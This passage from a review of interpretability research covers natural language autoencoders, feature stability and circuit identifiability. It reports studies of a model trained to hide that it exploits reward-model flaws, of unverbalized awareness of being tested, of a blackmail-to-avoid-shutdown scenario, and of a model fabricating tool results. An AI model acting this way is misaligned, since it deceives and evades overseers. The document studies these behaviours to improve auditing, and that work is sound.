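new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength. At high enough values, "rabbit" disappeared, but some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one did not change the rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the failures.

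Even the successes have another possible explanation, because a direction made from a text full of mice might make the word "mouse" more likely anywhere, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. They then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, which names no particular answer, and odd answers became more common than with a random direction. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used in choosing its answer, but the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and didn't seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

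The other case study looked at why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user in distress mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

They then counted how often the descriptions mentioned different languages in five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the eventual language well before the reply, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the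 prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They found such examples in the training data.

This is a stronger check than a plausible story, because the search could have found nothing. It supports the general theme of the descriptions, but not every detail. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the switching.

### Awareness of being tested

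Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently as a result. Researchers usually look for this recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

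Asking the model afterwards may prompt it to draw a conclusion it hadn't drawn before, and a deceptive model could lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA instead. They picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's response in each transcript and had a language model check the NLA's descriptions at those tokens for signs that Opus recognised a test. They counted a transcript as showing recognition if the language model flagged at least one description. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the language model agreed with them 97% of the time.

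For comparison, they applied the same procedure to 50 ordinary coding sessions. Two (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers took 4% as the approximate noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

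A transcript counts as aware if the grader flags any one of its 50 descriptions, so small errors add up. If the grader wrongly flagged just 0.1% of descriptions, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, because 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The coding sessions provide a check on this, but there are only 50 of them, so the true noise level could be from under 1% to about 14%. Results just above 5% are therefore weak evidence, but the 26% result is much harder to dismiss.

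The researchers also checked whether the measure changed as expected. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several changes were within the noise. They also added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations. The rate rose on all six evaluations they tried, and fell when they subtracted the direction. The NLA may partly have been reading the added direction itself, so the rewritten prompts are the more natural test.

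In a simulated scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, however, it voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected it. Sampling only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long could explain some of the misses, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the voiced suspicion didn't mention it. The rates are therefore useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how often a model is aware of being tested.

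Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the sign § in its answer when it recognised a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. The sign gives researchers an approximate answer key for checking tools that read the model's internal states. They tested how well probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles could predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear. Each tool's score was the chance that it would rate a random case with the sign above a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Across four sets of prompts, the median score for the best version of each tool was 0.72 for the lens, 0.66 for the probes and 0.63 for the oracle. On one set, all three scored close to 0.5.

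The answer key is also imperfect. The sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of harmful requests from a safety benchmark, so it mostly tracks exam-like questions. Tools that look for wider suspicion could therefore score badly. Donnelly's team did not test NLAs, so it is unclear whether NLAs would do better.

### Finding a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The other researchers first trained Haiku on invented documents about a University of Oxford study listing 52 flaws in reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was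 doing so.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It succeeded only if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models, so noticing a habit such as the chocolate wasn't enough.

Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Those without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, received one that included chocolate, and found a description of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits but not for the idea that connected them.

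The NLA was not trained on the invented documents, but both its halves started as copies of the model under investigation, so they may have contained what that model had learned from the documents. A company auditing its own models would realistically have this advantage. The researchers had also found that their earlier scoring rules undervalued evidence from a model's internal states, so they added a rule that credited it. They settled the new rules before grading all the runs, but the change may have favoured NLAs somewhat.

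An auditor that fails at least 85% of the time is far from dependable, and the NLA didn't always help. When auditors could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. Results also depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned particular habits but never the reward models behind them.

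## Testing whether a translation is true

An NLA's training checks only whether the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from its description. Interpretability researchers have usually tested explanations by intervention, which is a stricter test.

### Changing Texas to California

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their diagram of how the model's features influenced one another showed a Texas feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". This suggested that the model first worked out the state and then its capital. To test this, they replaced the Texas feature with a California feature, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer.

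*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats this as the best standard available, though a laborious one. Somebody has to work through a diagram for each prompt, and people use a commercial model billions of times a day. The diagram also described a stand-in that researchers had trained to imitate Haiku, not Haiku itself. Researchers accept a stand-in if its outputs match the original's, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

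The test is still partly independent of the stand-in, because Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". If the stand-in had misrepresented how Haiku worked, its predictions would probably have failed. But the Texas and California features belonged to the stand-in, so the experiment doesn't prove that Haiku divides its computation in the same way.

### Identifying a state or describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can let the reconstructor rebuild an activation without correctly describing what the activation does, because the sentence only has to identify which activation it is. They call a sentence that allows this reconstruction sufficient, but not necessarily faithful.

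Their example is a description with two clauses. The first says that a state responds to apologetic words, such as "unfortunately", and the second says that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first. In that case, changing the second clause makes no difference to the score:

| Second clause | Can the reconstructor rebuild the activation? | What does it predict if someone suppresses the state? |
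|---|---|---|
| True: the model is deciding to soften bad news | Yes | Blunter answers, which is right |
| Missing | Yes | Nothing |
| False: the model is estimating the reader's social class | Yes | Less attention to class, which is wrong |

This is an extreme case, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, because a second clause will often shift the rebuilt activation a little. But the score then depends only on whether the shift brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and a false clause in similar words could bring it just as close.

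One objection is that editing a description can change what the model does. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, the model gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld reply that this evidence came from intervening and watching the model's answers, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the model might have reacted as it would to a prompt that said even numbers were penalized. The experiment shows that the activations influence the model's choice, but leaves open whether they represent a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers.

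Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained an NLA that scored almost as well as an ordinary one but wrote much less plausible descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that they gave the NLA a warm start that taught it to write implausible descriptions. After training, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary NLA. Judges found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA.

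### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the descriptions' claims about the source text and judge whether each was true. Many were false, and the share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even though reconstruction improved.

Claims about a text's theme, such as that it concerned Korea's Joseon dynasty, were more reliable than claims about details, such as a person's name or a quotation. The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more often true if they had appeared at earlier tokens. A repeated claim can still be false, however, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the verbalizer may make the same mistake on all of them.

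They also deleted claims one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims damaged it most, false but related claims less, and unrelated false claims least, though the results were noisy. Šekrst and Geld point out that a score that rewards closeness rather than truth would produce the same order. If the score strongly penalized false claims, they should also have become rarer during training.

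*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reran the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A language model split each description into claims and checked them against the source text. For four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims.

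One source sentence gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of someone whose stage name was Jonn Hart. The NLA's description indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it included several invented names. Descriptions like this are still informative. A language model that saw only a description from one of the released NLAs picked the text's true continuation from ten options 97 to 99% of the time.

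The two teams used different models and judges, which may be why one found a flat rate and the other a rising one. Neither found that better reconstruction makes the claims more accurate. An unsupported claim isn't always false, since the text may not show whether it's true. Both teams tested only claims about the text, so the error rate may differ for claims about what the model is planning or why.

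### Which claims the score depends on

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much individual details matter to the reconstruction, using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 1,517 specific claims, a language model replaced the claim with a false alternative and left the rest of the description unchanged. Dingeto then measured how much worse the rebuilt activation became.

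The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means the rebuilt activation points in exactly the right direction. This is a different measure from FVE. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, and about 4% lowered it by more than 0.02.

These figures are lower bounds, because the test misses some of what is present in the activation. When a topic was known to be there, the test succeeded only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7 or 8%, which is still small.

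The score seems to depend mainly on general meaning. Paraphrased descriptions kept 89% of it, while descriptions with the content words masked kept 4%. Many of the details may not have been in the activation. Probes recovered specific facts with an accuracy of only about 6% after correction for chance, compared with 18% for the general topic. This fits the finding that themes are more reliable than details. The verbalizer can often identify the topic, then fills in details that would suit it.

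### Private codes

A readable description could still be in a private code, with the reconstructor interpreting words differently from a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. Summarising the descriptions or removing their contradictions had a larger effect, but those changes also remove information.

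This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but weaker evidence against one that depends on false content. If "market" has come to stand for something else, the French word for a market might stand for it just as well.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small models trained on stories a computer had generated from a template. Each story gave a person, a place and an object before the point where Dingeto recorded the activation, and an activity and an ending after it. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description scored 0.94 even though it put her at a market with a mirror and added that she went on to paint.

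Changing any of those three false details lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while changing Mia's name, which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01. "Paint" could not have come from the activation, because the model had not yet read what Mia would do. The reconstructor had learned to treat the false words as signals for something other than their literal meaning.

All five runs of ordinary training produced such codes. To check that they were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. In the parts of the stories that carried codes, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their influence, so the second reconstructor wasn't simply worse overall.

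Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out private meanings. Suppose a verbalizer swaps "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it writes, and its reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. The rebuilt activations and the score stay the same, but a person reading the description gets the wrong animal. The proof does not establish how often trained NLAs do this. Dingeto found codes only in the story models, and looking for them in a released NLA requires a test with outside readers.

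### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

Denamganaï tested the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B on real conversations. A language model wrote a short, true account of some aspect of a conversation, then wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two of its claims. One false version, for example, changed a reality-shifting adventure to a time-travelling one. A second language model, the judge, read the NLA's description of one activation from near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true account.

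The score was the share of rivals that ranked below the true account, with ties counted as half. A judge can sometimes spot the true account from the line-up alone, so Denamganaï also ran the test with a description from the wrong conversation:

gain = (score with the right description − score with the wrong one) ÷ (1 − score with the wrong one)

For Qwen, the scores were 0.615 and 0.563, so the gain was 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. For Gemma it was 26%. The same judge gained over 99% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much more useful when the rival accounts described other conversations, since the judge then needed only the general topic.

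This result doesn't show that the NLA translated badly. A probe trained on the activations also did poorly on the altered details, so a single activation may not hold enough information about them. A person using an NLA would normally read descriptions of many tokens, and could check such details in the conversation itself.

In a second experiment, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that came with hints, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed Qwen's answer, and sometimes the hint named the option Qwen would have chosen anyway. The conversation does not reveal which happened, so Denamganaï could tell only by asking the same question again without the hint.

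A probe could find the difference in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Once Denamganaï had removed the shortcut of assuming that any hint towards a wrong answer had caused that answer, judges who read the descriptions recovered little of the difference. The translation had left out the kind of fact that people would want an NLA for, because they can't learn it by reading the conversation.

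Private codes don't explain these failures. Denamganaï tested for such codes by comparing how well each NLA's own reconstructor and one from the other NLA matched accounts to descriptions. With Qwen's descriptions, the outside reconstructor was about as good at telling true accounts from false ones. With Gemma's, the NLA's own reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more, but it did worse than the outside one when the true account was reworded. So one of the two NLAs shows some sign of a private code, but not consistently.

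### Three ways to improve the translations

Dingeto's remedy is to change the target model instead of the NLA. While the target model trains, simple probes try to predict chosen facts from its activations, and their errors count against the model:

total loss = loss on predicting text + w × loss of the probes

The weight w sets how much the probes matter. The model learns to keep those facts in a form that a probe can read. In the story models, new NLAs then translated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. The model's loss on predicting text rose by only 0.001.

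The benefit was smaller in Pythia-160M, a real but small language model. When Dingeto chose 64 words for the model to keep readable, 44% of the words that an NLA's description listed as being in the text were actually there, compared with 6% without the extra training. A newly trained probe was more reliable than the description, scoring a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, up from 82% without the extra training.

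The probe also worked when Dingeto replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. It ranked the true words above the false ones 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. So with this method, the probe can check claims that the NLA proposes.

The check covers only facts that somebody chose in advance. For words outside the chosen 64, it worked no better than in the ordinary model. The effect also mostly disappears within a few hundred steps if training continues without the extra probes. And a fact that stays readable in the model may play no part in its behaviour. The method is promising for questions that developers already know they will ask, but not for discovering an aim that nobody suspected.

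Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task. Normally it makes one guess at the activation, and true information may not reduce the error of that guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor must guess one of these four. A description correctly says the activation is horizontal. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error will be 0 or 4, an average of 2. The best average without the description is also 2, so training gives the verbalizer no credit for saying "horizontal".

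In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5), the original could equally well have been (1, 0) or (0, 1). Now the word "horizontal" settles it, and the verbalizer earns a reward. Averaged over tests of how informative they were, the descriptions improved about as much during training as with the usual method, and fewer of their claims lacked support:

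| Model | Unsupported claims, Anthropic's NLA | Usual method, rerun | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | not tested | 81% | 73% |

The improvement appears in all three models, but most claims still lack support. Lek and colleagues also caution that differences in how they ran the models make it harder to attribute the improvement to the new objective alone.

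Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests that resemble real audits but have known answers. For one test, they collected essays, old books and blog posts, and asked Qwen3-8B to identify the essay writer's native language, the book's period or the blogger's age. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This is some of the best evidence that NLAs can bring out information that a model has but doesn't report. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the advantage of the descriptions depends on which model reads the text.

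In another test, researchers gave the model a clerical task it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. Descriptions of the made-up passages sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions of honest passages wrongly indicated that something was made up. The detection rate varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare NLAs on this test.

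Their improved NLA reads activations from many layers and a summary of activations from earlier tokens. It also ends with a short round of training in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When the researchers applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, an ordinary NLA attributed a notice about a Korean language event to the wrong universities. The NLA trained with the reward throughout gave a more accurate but less informative description, calling it an academic event at what was probably a university.

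This training neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, because the judge could not check them. It therefore improves the claims that readers could already check for themselves. It could mislead people who take accuracy about the text as a sign of accuracy about the model's motives.

Longer training didn't always help either. The NLAs got worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a maths answer, even while reconstruction kept improving. Neither longer training nor the new design made much difference on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would otherwise have done. They cite a study in which NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.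 But Denamganaï's probe did find the influence of a hint, so activations contain at least some of this information.

### Hypotheses that nobody can confirm

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with slower methods, rather than treating a single description as proof. They tested descriptions this way for the rigged code tool, where a diagram of features supported the descriptions, and for the replies in Russian, where they found the faulty training data.

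This is a good defence for cases like these. A tool that is often wrong can still save a lot of work if people can test its suggestions, since they lose only the time it takes to reject the bad ones. Even an error rate like those Lek and colleagues measured would not make such a tool useless.

Šekrst and Geld say that people can confirm a translation mainly when it describes ordinary behaviour, and not in the cases where they most need to. Nobody can observe, for example, whether a model believes that it is being tested. Auditors could verify the hidden objective in Claude Haiku 3.5 only because other researchers had planted it. With a model in public use, auditors have no known objective to check their findings against.

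They compare this with a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choices, but there is no such record of a model's beliefs.

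The NLA's measure of a model's awareness of being tested mostly moved as expected when researchers changed the prompts or the activations. This shows that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but a state that only tracked artificial phrasing or the format of an exam could behave the same way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly ruled out such alternatives. They included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safety training, which can look much like safety tests. The descriptions rarely suggested that the model thought these conversations were tests, so an alarming subject was not enough to trigger the measure. A similar comparison could check whether the measure responds to format. When a student pastes in a real exam question, the text looks like a test even though nobody is testing the model. A state that represents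 a belief about being tested should respond less strongly to this text than one that represents the format.

So the rejoinder is too strong if it means nobody can ever gather evidence about a state they can't observe. Different accounts of the state make different predictions, which researchers can test, but each test rules out only the alternatives somebody has thought of.

Šekrst and Geld propose a way to run some of these tests with fewer resources. Researchers would separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that describes what the state does, then rewrite only the second part. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the score did not support the claim about what the state does, and researchers should mark that claim as unverified. If the activation changes, they can add the difference to the target model's activation and check whether the model's behaviour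 changes as predicted.

They also want developers to publish how often an NLA's checkable claims are false, and readers to assume that its claims about motives are wrong at least as often. That assumption is a sensible precaution, but nobody has measured whether the two error rates are related.

Hidden aims would remain the hardest case. If a model would act on an aim only in rare circumstances, changing the internal state behind that aim might have no visible effect in an ordinary conversation. Researchers would have to guess those circumstances to tell whether the description was false or they had tested it under the wrong ones.

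## Do repeated analyses find the same thing?

Most of the findings so far come from one run of one tool on one model. Researchers can repeat such an analysis in four ways, and a mismatch means something different in each:

| Repetition | What changes | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same tool, run again | Random choices during the run, or the inputs and tokens that researchers pick | The answer is partly luck |
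| Same tool, trained again | The random numbers that training starts from | The data fit more than one answer |
| Different tool | The method | One tool distorts the network, or each shows a different part of it |
| Same study, different or updated model | The model | The finding is not general, or the tool no longer fits |

A match is not proof either, because a tool with a consistent bias repeats its mistakes.

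### Running the same tool again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer chooses each word at random according to its probability, so it can describe the same activation differently each time. Activation oracles' answers vary too, so Bauer and colleagues kept only those that most attempts agreed on. A model that always picks the most probable word will give the same answer every time, but readers won't see the other answers it could have given.

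The choice of token matters even when the wording is fixed. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million descriptions, covering every token in their transcripts. They then checked which ones mentioned what an auditor would look for, such as an attacker's instruction hidden in a document. On three of four datasets, only 1 to 30% did. Descriptions of tokens inside a hidden instruction mentioned the attack 13 to 66 times as often as descriptions of tokens outside it. Two auditors who sampled different tokens could therefore reach different conclusions about the same transcript.

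Auditors can choose tokens well without running the model. Torrielli's team trained a simple method to rank tokens by the structure of the chat, such as who wrote a token and where it came in the message. On three datasets, describing only the top 5% of tokens kept about 96% of the success rate of describing them all. It is harder to choose the layer in advance, and that choice affected whether auditors found Claude Haiku 3.5's planted objective.

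Similar problems affect the search for circuits, which are small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers usually measure how much each connection affects the output, average the results over many prompts, and keep the most important connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this procedure on GPT-2 small and two Llama models. They resampled the prompts 100 times, reworded them, and varied settings such as whether to average by mean or median. Small changes often produced very different circuits.

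Better measurement would remove only part of this variation. In GPT-2 small, the researchers also calculated each connection's effect exactly, without the usual approximations, and the effects still varied widely between prompts for the same task. A circuit based on the average may not describe what happens on any particular prompt.

### Training the tool again

A sparse autoencoder starts its training from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much this matters in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the starting numbers.

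The features come in no particular order, so the researchers first paired them across analyses to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activation, and the researchers did the pairing separately for each kind of direction. A pair counted as shared if both pairings chose the same partner and both dot products were at least 0.7, with all directions scaled to length 1. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) meet the threshold because their dot product is 0.8, but (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) don't because theirs is 0.6.

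The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in a second autoencoder responded to word fragments. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder might never have found the first feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that these dictionaries are useful ways of dividing up activations, not complete lists of the features a network uses.

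Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a more reassuring explanation. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52% appeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models and matching rules differ. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments. Switching them off did much less damage than switching off a quarter as many stable features.

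The unstable features also had something in common across runs. Together they covered much the same region of activation space, but each run divided it differently. In a toy case with three numbers per activation, two runs might find these features:

- Run A: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)
- Run B: (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔)

No feature from A has a dot product above ⅔ with any feature from B, so none match at the 0.7 threshold. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. When Gerasimov's team built artificial data with this kind of structure, autoencoders recovered the shared space but not the individual features. Such structure can therefore explain unstable features, though it may not explain every one in a real model.

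Several changes make features more repeatable, but each has a drawback or a limit. Longer training lowered the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%. The older kind of autoencoder, which penalises the use of features, had almost no unstable ones, but it rebuilt activations less accurately than the kind that keeps only the strongest features. The most promising fix was to pool features from several runs, keep those that recur most often, and train briefly starting from those features. The result rebuilt activations nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder, but researchers have to train several autoencoders first.

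Two autoencoders can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well and still learn mostly different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million activations. With 5 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was close to that of the large run, but only 2% of features closely matched between the two, rising to 29% with 50 million activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how stable the features are alongside the reconstruction score.

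### Several explanations that all fit

Sometimes the evidence fits more than one explanation, however carefully researchers repeat the analysis. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could determine it uniquely.

The dead-salmon paper by Méloux and colleagues gives a small example. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Neurons A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. To find the circuit, a researcher fixes some neurons at 0 and checks whether the output still equals X. It does when only A is left free, when only B is, and when both are, so three circuits pass the test. Choosing the smallest still leaves two, because A alone and B alone are the same size.

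Forcing individual neurons to 0 while X is 1 does help:

| Explanation | Output normally | Output with A forced to 0 | Output with B forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B matters | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both matter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both neurons predicts every result.

Interventions don't always settle which explanation of a network is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then accept either.

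The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps, making more than 45,000 explanations in total. One reason there are so many is that the cutoff between "off" and "on" for a neuron can be set in more than one place. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If values above 0.5 count as "on", the neuron computes "or". If only values above 1.5 count, it computes "and".

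The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and using interventions to look for each in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

Language models are very different from this network, and the number of explanations might not grow with a network's size. In the experiments, that number rose steeply as the hidden layers got wider but fell when the network had to learn several functions at once, as language models do. A larger network that recognised handwritten digits still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown.

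Having several explanations isn't always a problem. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour can likewise use any explanation that predicts the effect of the change. But explanations whose predictions have matched on every test so far may differ in new situations, where safety researchers especially want to know what a model will do.

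### Comparing with an untrained network

An analysis can also repeat perfectly while telling people little about what a network learned. To check for this, the dead-salmon paper proposes running the same analysis on copies of the network with random internal numbers:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. A small p means random copies rarely do as well.

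Méloux and colleagues applied the test to BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. A probe can often get the answer from the text itself, even in a random network, so the test measures only what training added. A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, and later layers may use it.

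Descriptions of autoencoder features have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on Pythia models with autoencoders trained on randomised copies of those models. An automatic scorer often rated the feature descriptions about equally well for both. However, features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while those in the random models mostly responded to one or a few.

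Retraining the autoencoders can also reveal the difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell sharply when they used a random version of GPT-2, although descriptions of its features could still score well. Checking both the descriptions and whether the features reappear is therefore more informative than checking either alone.

### An outside group tries a laboratory's method

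Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to reproduce on GPT-2 small Anthropic's method for diagramming a model's computation. The researchers trained their own simplified stand-in for the model and wrote their own code to build the diagrams.

They chose a task that other researchers had studied with a different tool. The model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Those researchers had found neurons that make years after the starting year more likely and years before it less likely, whatever the starting year is.

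The replication partly succeeded. The diagram led to features that promoted larger numbers, and some unexpectedly tracked whether a number was odd or even. But the most influential feature for 18, one of the likely answers, depended little on the starting year and could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature affected the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14.

An outside group got the method to work and found relevant features with it, but those features didn't divide up the task the way the neurons had. The stand-in may represent the computation differently from GPT-2. The comparison was also uneven, because the Goodfire researchers selected features using one prompt, while the earlier study combined results from many.

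### When the model changes

Developers keep training their models, which can break a tool that used to work. In experiments by Dingeto, probes fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there in a different form. Dingeto restored the probes in all nine cases by fitting an affine map, which multiplies the new activations by a table of numbers and adds a constant list:

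old activation ≈ M × new activation + c

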